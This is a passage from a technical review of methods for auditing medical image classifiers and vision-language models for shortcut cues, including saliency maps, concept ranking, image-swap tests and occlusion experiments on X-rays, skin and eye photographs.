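| Spurious network on films with the cue, against an ideal map that marks only the cue | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
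| Normal against spurious network, on films with the cue (the false-alarm measure) | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |
| Normal against spurious network, on films without the cue | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |

The first row shows that the maps marked the tag when the network relied on it, but largely missed the blur. The false-alarm measure shows a more serious problem. When a film carried a tag, a normal network's maps looked moderately similar to those of a network that depended on the tag. The normal network's maps also scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the ideal map of the tag. On the dog photographs, the normal network's plain gradient map matched the tag better than the spurious network's did (0.76 against 0.71). A bright patch over a hospital marker is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the marker. For the same reason, a bright patch over the right cells is weak evidence that a VLM used them.

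The last row imitates an auditor who does not know the cue and only has films without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no reliable warning in this situation. Most of the similarities are low, so the two networks' maps did differ, and the numbers alone do not quite support that conclusion. But an auditor usually has no normal network for comparison, and a difference between two maps does not reveal a tag that appears in neither.

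Their experiment with people tests this situation more directly. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told one group about possible spurious cues and told the other nothing. Some participants saw only the classifier's predictions, and others also saw one of three kinds of explanation:

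- SmoothGrad maps.
- Scores from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly the output responds to a concept the user has chosen.
- The training images that had most influenced the prediction.

Participants who had not been told about the cues gave the spurious classifier a median rating of 3 when shown any of the explanations, and 4 when shown only its predictions. The explanations lowered their ratings but did not lead them to reject it. Among those who had been told, only the TCAV group rejected it, with a median of 2. The study used images of dogs, and probably few participants were radiologists, so the result may not hold exactly in a hospital. Still, it is a good reason for clinicians to write their list of suspected cues before they see a heat map.

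TCAV also raised fewer false alarms than the saliency maps did. But it detected the tag and the stripes only when the researchers tested those concepts by name, and it detected blur poorly even then. A program can instead cut images into segments and test each one without named concepts, but in the researchers' trial the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples.

### Testing thousands of words at once

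Another way round the need to name a cue is to test a very large number of names. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, do this for VLMs, with up to 20,000 common English words plus medical terms. Their method, Visual Concept Ranking (VCR), has four steps:

1. A separate model that matches pictures with text scores every image in a test set against every word. A photograph of a tattooed arm would score high for "tattoo".
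2. The auditor runs the VLM on each image with a fixed prompt and records its internal values just before it answers. For each word, a linear regression finds the direction in those values that best predicts the word's scores.
3. The auditor computes the gradient of the answer's log probability, for example that of "malignant", and measures how much it rises or falls along each word's direction. The average over all images is the word's importance.
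4. The auditor repeats the process on resampled sets of images and keeps the words whose importance differs reliably from zero. The threshold is 0.05 divided by the number of words, or 0.0000025 for 20,000 words.

The statistical threshold is less strict than it looks, because the repeats draw on the same images and so are not independent evidence. Running more repeats would make almost any small effect pass. The ranking is more useful than the significance test. It is also fast, taking at most about 90 seconds for 20,000 words and one layer on a single graphics card.

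Janizek and colleagues tested VCR on simple drawings with planted cues. In one version, red objects always went with the label "positive", while green objects appeared in 10% of positive training images and 90% of negative ones. The VLM could therefore learn that green meant "negative". The researchers reversed this pattern in the audit images, where green appeared in 80% of positive images and 20% of negative ones.

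Across 60 models trained on six such pairs of features, VCR gave the right direction for the reversed cue's effect 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a method that only correlated each word's scores with the model's answers. The correlation method resembles MA-MONET, a version of the MONET software for finding concepts associated with a model's outputs or errors.

The same confusion could easily arise in a hospital. Suppose a model reads the lungs properly and ignores the corner marker, but the marker appears mostly on films of patients with pneumonia in the auditor's own set. The model's answers will then correlate with the marker, and a correlational method will wrongly flag the model as relying on it. When the training and audit images had the same mix of cues, however, the correlational method did slightly better than VCR. It also needs only the model's answers, while VCR needs the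 model's internal values and gradients, which outside auditors can't access for many commercial VLMs.

VCR could not reliably detect whether a model depended on an object's horizontal or vertical position. This matters for chest films because the patient's posture was one of the cues the COVID-19 networks used. Saliency maps are better suited to such cues, so an auditor has reason to use both methods.

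### What the words turned up in skin images

Janizek and colleagues applied VCR to OpenFlamingo, an open VLM, using the model to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant. They wanted to explain why adding worked examples to the prompt made the smaller version of the model more accurate for patients with darker skin and less accurate for patients with lighter skin.

The words that pushed the answer towards "malignant" included "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae", a medical term for small bleeds under the skin. The images that scored highest for both words showed blue or purple surgical ink, but an auditor who read only the words might have accepted the second as legitimate evidence. Both words were prominent for darker skin with or without the worked examples, and for lighter skin only without them.

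To check this, the researchers added four purple dots to computer-generated pictures of plain skin. The dots affected the model's score in exactly the three situations that VCR had predicted. The model's reliance on ink therefore depended on both the prompt and the patient's skin, so an audit of one prompt may not hold for another. Because the pictures contained no lesions, the experiment doesn't show how often ink would change a diagnosis.

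In the larger version of the model, words such as "collar", "neck", "teeth" and "hair" lowered the score for malignancy. The matching images showed faces and scalps, and generated pictures of such areas also scored lower than plain skin. Body site can be legitimate context, but a dermatologist would hardly find a lesion's location on the face reassuring, because many skin cancers occur there due to sun exposure.

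On chest X-rays, VCR highlighted the word "wiring", and the top images showed pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. The researchers did not test this by adding or removing wires, so the model's reliance on them is suspected but not confirmed.

### Cues without a place or a name

Some cues, such as a patient's sex, are spread across the whole image, and people cannot see them. OSCAR, a method from Achara and colleagues, tests whether a network relies on such an attribute by comparing its heat maps with those of two other networks. One predicts the attribute itself, and the other predicts the disease but was trained on data in which the attribute and the disease were unrelated.

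OSCAR divides each heat map into regions, ranks them by importance, and takes each region's median rank over all images. It then calculates the correlation, from −1 to 1, between the audited network's ranking and the attribute network's, after removing what the balanced network's ranking explains.

Achara and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 chest films in which nearly all the patients with pleural effusion were women and nearly all those without it were men. OSCAR's correlation was between 0.90 and 0.92, whether they divided the films by a regular grid or along visible edges. It fell towards zero as they added films that broke the link between sex and disease. A simple formula could recover sex about equally well from the internal features of the biased network (AUC 0.92) and the balanced one (0.91), so a test that only checked whether the features contained information about sex would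 have missed the difference OSCAR detected.

OSCAR, however, requires the auditor to name the attribute, have enough labelled data to train two more networks, and use images that line up with one another. Its results also depend on heat maps, which have the weaknesses already described. Knowing roughly where the cue lay did little to help remove it. When the researchers weakened the regions that OSCAR flagged on chest films, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 26% to 30% in one network and fell slightly in another.

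Zhang and colleagues check the data for differences in contrast and sharpness before anyone trains a diagnostic model. They randomly split 46,894 normal chest X-rays into two halves and altered the contrast or sharpness of one half. Because none of the X-rays showed disease, a network trained to tell the halves apart had to learn the alteration. They call such a network a "shortcut detective".

Each detector had to pass two tests. The first used COVID-19 X-rays from a health system where patients with and without the disease came from the same hospitals over the same months. A detector should find no difference between these groups, and the AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. This test guards against a detector that responds to the disease itself, which can also change the contrast of a lung. For the second test, the researchers added a contrast or sharpness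 difference between the groups in the same X-rays, and every detector separated them perfectly.

The researchers then examined COVIDx, the public collection released by the COVID-Net project. Sharpness separated its positive and negative films with an AUC of 0.84, and contrast with an AUC of 0.81. On three other COVID-19 collections, these AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. A diagnostic network trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on its own test films and 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three collections. A network trained on the films from the first exam had a lower AUC on its own test films, 0.78, but scored 0.75 to 0.79 on other collections.

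This pattern is consistent with a network that learned contrast or sharpness, but COVIDx may contain other cues that would produce the same drop. The detectives also separated computer-generated films from real ones, mainly by contrast, so audits that use generated images may be misleading.

### From suspect to test

Every tool described here can flag a cue that the model doesn't rely on or miss one that it does, so its output is a list of suspects. A cue counts against a model only once an intervention has shown that it is decisive. The auditor should therefore test every cue on the clinicians' original list, even if no tool highlighted it. A saliency map is likely to miss blur, for example, and VCR is likely to miss position. The auditor should put cues that the tools add on a separate list and test them on fresh images, because a cue chosen for standing out in one set of images will often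 look weaker in another.

*S²COPE* (2026) describes software that proposed phrases such as "orange circular marker" and "round sticker-like texture" for a collection of 29,967 skin images, without a list of artefacts to choose from. The researchers then inserted a coloured patch into images of malignant lesions that the model had classified correctly, and 74.9% of the answers became wrong. They used the phrases and some existing patch labels to filter patches out of the training data, which caught 83.4% of the images that contained artefacts. After they retrained the final part of the model, inserting the patch still made 59.9% of the answers wrong.

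## Testing whether the answer depends on the image at all

Before testing any region or suspected cue, the auditor has to check that the image affects the answer at all. A VLM may answer "is there a pneumothorax?" from the word "pneumothorax" and ignore the film. An auditor who missed this would misread every later test. For example, if erasing the corner marker left the answer unchanged, the auditor might conclude that the model relies on the lungs, even though erasing the lungs would also leave the answer unchanged.

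### The procedure

The auditor keeps the question word for word and changes only the image.

| What accompanies the question | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| No image, using the same model or a text-only control | How much the wording and background knowledge can score |
| A blank, noisy or irrelevant image | The model's default answer when there is nothing to read |
| Another patient's image with the same label | How much the answer varies with the image when the correct answer stays the same |
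| Another patient's image with the opposite label | Whether the answer changes when the correct answer does |

The auditor has to compare the results of both swaps, because neither is enough alone. If the answer stays the same after the same-label swap, it may still depend on the image, because the new film shows the finding too. If the answer changes after the opposite-label swap, the model may be one that changes its answers whenever the film changes.

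### Scores without an image

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of late 2025 the questions from six standard test sets, three of them medical, without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. The team also trained a small text-only language model on questions and answers from a chest X-ray test set. On new questions from that set, it outscored every leading VLM tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

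That result shows how much the questions reveal about the answers, but not that the VLMs use this information. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) adds that such a control sets only a lower bound on the information in the text, since a better text model might extract more.

Some of the information that lets a model answer without the image is in the answer options. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, tested 13 model configurations on six medical test sets. Average accuracy was 62.6% with the image, question and options, 54.0% without the image, and 29.7% with the options alone. In 306 questions the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others, and making the options more alike in these respects lowered accuracy by 6.6 points.

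Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each test set. Scores on the remaining questions can help to compare those three models, as Asadi and colleagues intended, but they don't measure how well a model reads images. Some of the removed questions were answered correctly by luck. If three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of the questions. The filter also tends to keep questions whose wording points to a wrong option. On what remained of a microscopy test set, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, below the 20% expected from guessing.

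GPT-5.1 generally scored lower when told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when it received only the question. An auditor who uses only the "guess" instruction may therefore underestimate how well a model can score from the text alone.

Blank images have a different weakness, which is that the drop in accuracy also depends on what a model answers by default. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) replaced the images in 60 Italian medical questions with blanks. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 27.9 points and that of three other models by 2.4 to 8.5, but these drops don't reliably rank the models by how much they use images. When Lotfinia and colleagues showed VLMs random noise or a photograph of a cat, the three that normally used the film answered "no" to every question about a finding, so their accuracy equalled the share of questions whose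 correct answer was no.

### Swapping in another patient's film

Lotfinia and colleagues therefore based their main test on swaps. They tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays from 1,608 patients. Of these questions, 1,852 asked whether a finding was present, and the rest asked whether a sentence from a report was accurate. The systems were five VLMs, two text-only controls and a vision-only reference, which applies a simple formula to image features and never receives the question's wording.

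They calculated three rates, using only finding questions that the system had answered correctly on the original film:

- The *unrelated-image answer rate* (UAR) is the percentage of these answers that stay the same under the same-label swap.
- The *opposite-label flip rate* (OFR) is the percentage that change under the opposite-label swap.
- The *swap specificity premium* (SSP) is OFR − (100 − UAR), the extra changes that occur when the label changes.

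The VLM Qwen3-VL-32B had an OFR of 48.4 and a UAR of 74.3. The same-label swap therefore changed 25.7% of the model's correct answers, and the model's SSP was 48.4 − 25.7 = 22.7.

The SSP is 0 both for a model that ignores the image (UAR 100, OFR 0) and for one that answers by coin toss (50 for each). A perfect reader scores 100. On the replacement films, the SSP also equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 100, so an SSP of 22.7 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 61%.

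Lotfinia and colleagues set their classification rule before running the opposite-label swap. A system "uses the image" if its SSP is reliably above zero, "ignores the image" if neither swap changes any answer, and is "unstable" otherwise. The table's first results column covers questions that require the film, and the others give the percentage of correct answers that changed.

| System | Group | Balanced accuracy | Opposite-label swap | Marked region covered | Equal area elsewhere covered |
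|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | Uses image | 63 | 54 | 30 | 10 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Uses image | 61 | 48 | 18 | 14 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Uses image | 57 | 53 | 34 | 15 |
| Vision-only reference | Uses image | 66 | 60 | 6 | 3 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Unstable | 49 | 15 | 40 | 48 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Ignores image | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MedGemma-27B, text only | Ignores image | 53 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
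| DeepSeek-R1-7B, text only | Ignores image | 43 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three systems gave answers that did not depend on the image, but two of them never received one. The third, LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, was the only one of the five VLMs to fail this test, and it answered yes to every finding question. All eight systems fell into the same groups on 1,380 questions from CheXpert, another hospital's collection.

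The stronger text-only control scored 55.3% overall, partly because of the mix of questions. It answered yes to 92.6% of the finding questions, so it scored 91.8% on a block of films that all showed the finding. On CheXpert, where "no" was more often correct, it scored 47.1%, below the 52.9% it would have scored by always answering no.

### The same films with the region covered

The last two columns of the table come from 452 cases, each a film with one box that radiologists had drawn around the finding. Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the box, then an equal area elsewhere, usually its mirror image on the other side of the chest. In every system that used the image, covering the box changed more answers than covering the other area, though the difference was only about four points for Qwen3-VL-32B. Mistral-Small-4-119B's figures are based on only 25 correct answers.

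The boxes were a weak point. Two radiologists reviewed 120 of them and judged that only 58 and 47, respectively, marked the finding's main location. Some findings also had several boxes, and the test covered only one at a time. MedGemma-1.5-4B changed 70% of its correct answers on pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), but this figure is hard to interpret because each radiologist accepted at most one oedema box in any sample they rated.

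An auditor cannot treat high confidence as a sign that the model used the marked region. Qwen3-VL-32B's average confidence was 82.3% for correct answers that changed when the region was blacked out and 93.5% for those that stayed the same. The other systems that used the image showed the same pattern. This is not very surprising, since a borderline answer is easier to change.

Two radiologists read 200 of the films, half of them with the finding, and scored 86.0% and 82.0%. The systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. When the box was black, one radiologist changed 38% of their correct answers and the other 13%, while the three VLMs that used the image changed 21–28%. The radiologists were told to judge from the rest of the film if necessary, so their rates partly reflect how much evidence remained outside the box and don't give an auditor a clear human standard for how many answers should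 change.

An earlier version of the paper covered nine systems and reported that a text-only model's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from a radiologist's. On the balanced set of 200 films, both radiologists beat every system. Systems can appear to beat radiologists on a second set of 80 films because every film in it had the finding. LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% on that set by always saying yes, and the text-only control scored 83.8%, while the majority vote of three radiologists scored 76.3%.

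### Mismatched, scrambled and lookalike images

Multiple-choice questions have no single opposite label, but an image can be swapped for one that makes a wrong option correct. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this for 40 questions in *The Illusion of Readiness*, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They interpret the drop as brittle reliance on learned links between images and answers. The two scores are also good evidence that GPT-5 used the images, because they add up to 135%. A model that ignored the images would choose the same option both times and could be right only once per question, so its scores could not add up to more than 100%.

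*Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Krishna Murali and Vashist, 2026) tested three versions of a VLM on 400 questions from four medical test sets. One was the general-purpose original, and the other two had been trained with rewards for correct answers to medical questions, one with images and one without. Each version answered the questions with the real image, with a plain grey image, and with an image from another question in the same test set.

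Their *Visual Reliance Score* (VRS) is accuracy with the real image minus accuracy with the mismatched one. For the original model, 26.8% of answers were correct only with the real image and 14.0% only with the mismatched one, which gives a VRS of about 13 points. On one radiology test set, training with images raised the VRS from 9 to 17 points, while the share of answers that changed with the image fell from 43% to 29%. Zafar and colleagues interpret this drop as a loss of visual dependence. It could also mean that the model switched less often between wrong answers, so an auditor should report both figures.

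On pathology questions, the version trained without images scored 56% with the correct image and 65% with a mismatched one, a VRS of −9 points. The confidence interval ran from −21 to +5, so the difference may be due to chance. The replacement images were also random. For a yes-or-no question, a random image often has the same correct answer as the original, and a model that reads the random image properly will then score well.

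In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Krishna Murali and colleagues (2026) replaced test images with *hard negatives*, images that look very similar to the original but have a different recorded answer. This lowered four related models' scores by at most 6.5 points on medical test sets, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. The team then trained a model called CORAL, giving it a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.5 if its answer changed when a hard negative replaced the image.

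Training made CORAL more accurate, but not clearly more dependent on the image. Its accuracy rose from 56.5% to 63.3%, and the share of questions it got wrong with the real image but right with a shuffled one fell from 14% to 6%. Its VRS rose from about 13 to 16.5 points, but this increase was not statistically significant. Its accuracy without any image rose more, from 34.5% to 50.8%, and the share of its answers that stayed the same when the image was shuffled rose from 52% to 70%.

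The hard negatives may be part of the reason. The recorded answer for the replacement image seems to belong to that image's own question, so the correct answer to the question the model is answering may be the same for both images. Some pairs had a similarity of 1.00 and may have been the same picture.

The two papers also define shuffling differently. The first describes swapping in an image from another question, and the second describes cutting the original image into small squares and rearranging them. Yet their accuracy figures for the three models they share are identical, so it is unclear which operation produced them. An auditor who cites a VRS should state exactly what replaced the image.

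### When the anatomy is unusual

*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tests models on images of rare anatomy that contradict the expected answer, without editing or swapping any images. It asks simple questions, such as how many kidneys are visible, about 100 images of rare anatomy and 100 of typical anatomy. A model that answers from expectation does well on the typical images and fails on the rare ones.

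Twenty-five VLMs averaged 71% accuracy on typical anatomy and 28% on rare anatomy, while three medical students averaged 91% and 83%. When a patient's kidneys had fused into one, the models answered that there were two 96% of the time. Within one family of models, increasing the size from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters raised accuracy on rare anatomy only from 25.0% to 25.9%. Warning the models that the anatomy might be unusual raised accuracy by 4 to 14 points for seven of eight models and lowered it for the other. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

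These failures don't prove that the models ignored the images, since a model may use an image and still fail to recognize that two kidneys have joined. Mayer and colleagues found that the models' image features separated typical from rare anatomy only weakly, but they averaged those features, which could have hidden small differences. The test is useful for an audit because it shows how often a model gives the expected answer when the image contradicts it, whatever the cause.

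### When the prompt includes a report

In practice, a VLM may receive much more text than a question. In *ModaLens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) tested MedGemma-27B on 3,199 chest films with and without the written radiology report. They replaced each film with another, usually from the same patient, and kept the text fixed. The answer changed in 20.9% of trials without the report and in only 4.3% with it.

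Many of the unchanged answers were probably right, because the label for the finding changed in only about a fifth of the trials. But when the report was present and the prompt was slightly different, the model changed its answer about equally often whether the label changed (4.3%) or not (4.8%), so the few changed answers did not track the finding. Warning the model that the report might be wrong made no significant difference. Relying on a correct report can be reasonable, but a model that passes a swap test with a bare question may largely stop using the image once it has the patient's record. An audit should use the same text that the model will receive in the clinic.

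### Refusals, and what a pass leaves open

Refusals can distort all of these rates. Gu and colleagues removed the images from 175 questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without them. GPT-5 scored 37.7%, well above the 20% expected from guessing, while GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it often refused to answer, which is the safer behaviour. When Asadi and colleagues asked about images they had not attached, the leading models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average.

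Leaving refusals out can be misleading too. The text-only control in the study by Lotfinia and colleagues declined 251 of the 696 questions about report sentences, and its score of 55.3% excludes them. Counting every non-answer as wrong lowers the score to 49.8%. With a shorter prompt that omitted the instruction to answer in one word, that control and two of the VLMs answered fewer than 2% of the 452 questions about boxed findings. An auditor should report non-answers separately and calculate each score with and without them.

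Even a pass shows only that the model uses something in the image, because a swap changes the whole film, including the patient's build, the scanner and any devices. Suppose drains appear on 80% of the films with a pneumothorax and 5% of those without, and a model answers yes whenever it detects a drain. Its sensitivity on the replacement films is 80% and its specificity 95%, so its SSP is 75, over three times that of Qwen3-VL-32B. It would pass easily and still miss every pneumothorax without a drain. Matching the replacement films for drains would expose this model, but an auditor would think to do that only if they already suspected drains.

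The vision-only reference is a real example of this uncertainty. It changed more answers under the opposite-label swap than any other system, but covering the radiologists' box changed only 6% of its correct answers. It may have relied on cues outside the relevant region, on evidence spread across the lungs, or on parts of the finding that lay outside the box.

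## Covering the region, or everything else

Occlusion covers one part of an image and leaves the rest unchanged, so an auditor can separate the effect of the lungs from that of a drain beside them, which swapping in another patient's film cannot do. If a model still detects pneumonia when the lungs are covered, it is presumably relying on something else. This inference holds only if the cover hid all the relevant evidence, added no new clue and did not disturb the model in some other way.

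### Two designs that answer different questions

In one design, researchers train and test a new network on images with the region covered. Its score shows how much information about the disease remains outside the region. In the other, they take a model already trained on whole images and cover the region only at test time, which shows what that model uses.

Only the second design tests the model under audit, but it uses a kind of image that was absent from the model's training. The first design avoids this problem by training a new network on thousands of covered images, but that network is not the one that will be used on patients.

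If a network trained without the region scores well, the pixels outside it contain useful information, but the audited model may not use it. If that network scores at chance, the audited model probably can't gain much from those pixels either, provided the training set was large enough. When the audited model itself is tested on covered images, a score well above chance is evidence that it uses pixels outside the region. A low score is harder to interpret, because the cover itself may have disrupted its predictions.

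### Lesions and optic discs removed

The early experiments covered the relevant region. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) trained networks on three covered versions of magnified skin photographs. The first version blacked out the lesion along its outline to remove its colour and texture. The second blacked out a box around the lesion to remove the shape of its border as well. The third used a black square of 250 by 250 pixels on an image of 299 by 299, about 70% of the picture, to hide the lesion's size too. Dermatologists use all of these features.

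A network shown images with no lesion visible still scored an AUC above 67%, the level 157 German dermatologists had reached on whole photographs. The comparison is unfair to the dermatologists, who judged a different selection of 100 images. One of the study's two collections was a teaching atlas full of textbook cases, on which a standard diagnostic checklist scored 91.7%. The result is still good evidence that the photographs contain diagnostic information outside the lesion.

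Some of that information may have come from the squares used to cover the lesions. Bissoto and colleagues centred each square on its lesion, which revealed the lesion's position. They also enlarged the square when a lesion did not fit, so the largest lesions had the largest squares.

In *Deep learning on fundus images detects glaucoma beyond the optic disc* (2021), Hemelings, Elen and colleagues ran a similar experiment on photographs of the back of the eye. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and doctors look for it mainly at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Networks trained on images with the disc removed still detected the disease well. Glaucoma also thins the nerve fibres around the disc, so some of the evidence these networks used may have been legitimate.

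Neither team tested a network trained on whole images with the region covered, so neither could show what such a network uses.

### Lungs removed, lungs alone

Sourget and colleagues combined the two designs. They used 93,203 frontal chest films from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and software-drawn lung outlines. They made five versions of every film:

- the whole film
- the film with the lungs blacked out along their outline
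- the film with a box around the lungs blacked out
- the lungs alone, cut out along their outline
- the box around the lungs alone

They trained the same type of network on each version to detect an enlarged heart, pneumonia, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), pneumothorax and pleural effusion, then tested every network on every version.

Every network did well when the training and test films were masked the same way. The AUC for effusion was between 0.85 and 0.93 with every type of masking. The lowest AUC for pneumonia was 0.74, from the networks trained with the whole box blacked out.

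A simple formula that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored between 0.60 (pneumonia) and 0.77 (enlarged heart). The networks beat it on every finding, so what remained of the image outside the lungs was more informative than those three facts. The formula did not include the ward, the scanner or any tubes, which the networks may have been able to detect.

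The networks trained on whole films are more relevant to an audit. For all five findings, they did better on films without the lungs than on films with only the lungs. When shown only the lungs, cut out along their outline, the networks had an AUC near or below 0.5 for atelectasis, effusion and pneumonia. Their AUC was considerably higher when they were shown the whole box around the lungs.

For an enlarged heart and an effusion, this is roughly what an auditor should expect of a sound model, because the evidence lies largely outside the lung outline. Atelectasis can also show through the shadow of the heart, which the outline leaves visible. The result for pneumonia is harder to reconcile with a sound model, although the software that draws the outline may exclude a dense patch of pneumonia and so leave it uncovered.

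Sourget and colleagues tested how far from the lungs the useful pixels lay by gradually enlarging the masks and retesting the networks trained on whole films. If the results had come from disease extending just past the lung outline, a small enlargement should have removed most of the signal. For most findings, however, the biggest drop came only when the mask hid most of the film, and the AUC for pneumonia stayed above chance until the mask hid all of it. In the reverse test, the visible area had to grow well beyond the lungs before the scores came close to those on whole films.

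A radiology resident with five years' experience then read 75 of the films, three for each combination of finding and masking. In films without the lungs, the resident found 2 of 35 instances of disease. Both were in films masked with the tight outline, and one was an enlarged heart in plain view. The resident found none in films with the box blacked out. This makes it unlikely that the networks were using ordinary radiological signs in films without the lungs. However, the resident was the only reader, did not know the direction of the beam, and also found some of the whole films difficult.

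The poor scores on lungs alone may only reflect that a pair of lungs on a black background was too unlike the training films. Sourget and colleagues compared the network's internal features for whole and covered films, on a scale where 1 means the features point in the same direction. The average was 0.90 for films without lungs but only 0.76 for lungs alone. The scores on films without lungs are more persuasive evidence, because an unfamiliar image can easily destroy a signal but is unlikely to create one that tracks the disease.

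Sourget and colleagues expected networks trained with the lungs covered to do badly on films from another hospital, because shortcuts often don't transfer. On whole films from ChestX-ray14, these networks scored between 0.51 and 0.63. Networks trained on only the lungs, cut out along their outline, did no better overall, scoring between 0.53 and 0.60. For both groups, the test films differed from the training films in two ways, since they came from a new hospital and had nothing covered, so the test could not isolate the effect of a shortcut.

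### A glaucoma result that looked clean

The same team repeated the experiment on Chákṣu, a set of 1,345 eye photographs from three cameras, and got nearly the opposite result. Networks trained and tested with the optic disc blacked out had an AUC of 0.58, which fell to 0.44 when a box covered the disc. The AUC was 0.68 with whole photographs and 0.78 with the disc alone. An auditor might conclude that glaucoma networks trained on these photographs rely on the optic disc, as they should.

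A further test cast doubt on this. Doctors look for glaucoma by comparing the disc with the cup, the hollow at its centre, and the size of the disc alone is not a sign of the disease. Sourget and colleagues enlarged the cut-out only in the glaucoma images. The AUC of the network trained on discs alone rose to 1.00 at the smallest enlargement and stayed there. The network trained without discs also scored higher at first as the black patches on the glaucoma images grew.

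Both networks had therefore learned to associate a larger disc with glaucoma. People with large healthy discs would be at risk of false alarms, and disc size varies between populations. Occlusion could not have exposed this, because the cue lies inside the relevant region. The 0.78 for discs alone may also partly reflect the cut-out, because its sharp black edge makes the disc's size easy to detect. The team ran this test only on networks trained with masks, so it is unknown whether the network trained on whole photographs relies on disc size as heavily.

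### Covering parts of an image for a VLM

Retraining a VLM is usually impractical, so auditors cover parts of the image at test time. In *SHOVIR*, Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues (2026) do this with models that write whole radiology reports. They took two collections of chest X-rays on which radiologists had boxed the findings, and they labelled each box with a disease. They then compared the report on the original X-ray with reports on copies that had particular boxes covered.

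Covering parts of a film can reveal two failures. In a *direct shortcut*, the report still mentions a finding after its box has been covered. In a *contextual shortcut*, covering another disease on the film causes the report to drop a finding whose own box is intact. Across eight VLMs, both patterns varied widely with the model and the collection. The models that wrote the best reports on clean films were not necessarily the ones whose findings depended most on the right region.

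Both labels can be too harsh. A model may still report a finding after its box is covered because the signs extend past the box. A model may also stop reporting fluid in the lungs when the enlarged heart beside it is hidden, but a radiologist might become less certain too, because heart failure often causes both. The auditor should check whether clinicians listed the enlarged heart as legitimate context before calling this a shortcut.

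Reports also vary from one run to the next. *Closing the Perception-Report Gap in Chest CT Reporting through Autoregressive Finding Decisions* (2026) measures this variation by generating a second report from the unchanged scan. It divides each chest CT into six slabs from bottom to top and hides one at a time. With the third slab hidden, 39.5% of the reports that had correctly mentioned an enlarged heart no longer did so, compared with 0.4% on the unchanged repeat. Hiding the lower slabs had the most effect on hernias. Findings tended to disappear from the reports when the relevant anatomy was hidden, which is hard to explain if the model was not using the scan.

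### Why a large region contrast can mislead

*MedVIGIL* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 VLMs on images with either the relevant region or everything else covered. Radiologists wrote five answer options for each question and drew a box around the evidence. In one version of the image, everything outside the box is greyed out, and the correct answer stays the same. In the other, the box is greyed out, and the correct answer becomes the option for insufficient evidence. The *region contrast* is the accuracy on the first version minus the accuracy on the second. A radiologist who did not help build the test answered the same questions.

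| Reader | Only the region visible: correct (%) | Region hidden: correctly declined (%) | Region contrast (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 91.0 | 86.5 | +4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.6 | 41.7 | +22.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.9 | 49.0 | +12.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.3 | 28.1 | +41.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.0 | 13.5 | +49.5 |
| GPT-4o | 40.6 | 37.0 | +3.6 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 12.0 | 39.1 | −27.1 |

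The radiologist's contrast is small because they were nearly always right on both versions. A perfect reader would score 0, while a model that ignored the image, guessed 40% of the answers from the wording and never declined would score +40, close to Gemini 3 Flash's score. The contrast is therefore a poor measure of whether a model uses the region. Jiang and colleagues recognise part of this problem and combine the contrast with accuracy on the hidden-region images in their overall score.

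The two accuracies are more useful when added together because, as with GPT-5's two scores on swapped images, the total can't exceed 100% for a model that ignores the image. The radiologist's scores add up to 177.5%. Among the 16 models, only GPT-5.5 (109.9%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (106.3%) exceed 100%. The others may well use the image too, since a model that uses the region but rarely declines to answer would also fall short of 100%.

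Even a total above 100% doesn't establish that a model declined because the evidence was covered. It may have reacted to a grey patch in the middle of the picture. The test has no version with an equal patch over an irrelevant area, which would help to distinguish the two explanations.

Some failures to decline are also debatable. In one case, the question is whether a head scan shows mass effect, meaning something is pushing the brain out of place. With the box greyed out, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash still answered yes, which counted as an error. Displaced tissue outside the box might justify that answer, although the radiologist declined to answer.

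### Repairing the mask

**The outline reveals anatomy.** Blacking out the lungs along their edges still shows their size and shape, and blacking out the heart this way would show that it is enlarged almost as well as the heart itself. Covering the region with a box hides its outline but not its size or position. Using the same size box in every image hides the region's size too, as long as the box is big enough for the largest region. An auditor can measure how much the masks reveal by training a small network on the masks alone, as black shapes on white, and testing how well it predicts the disease.

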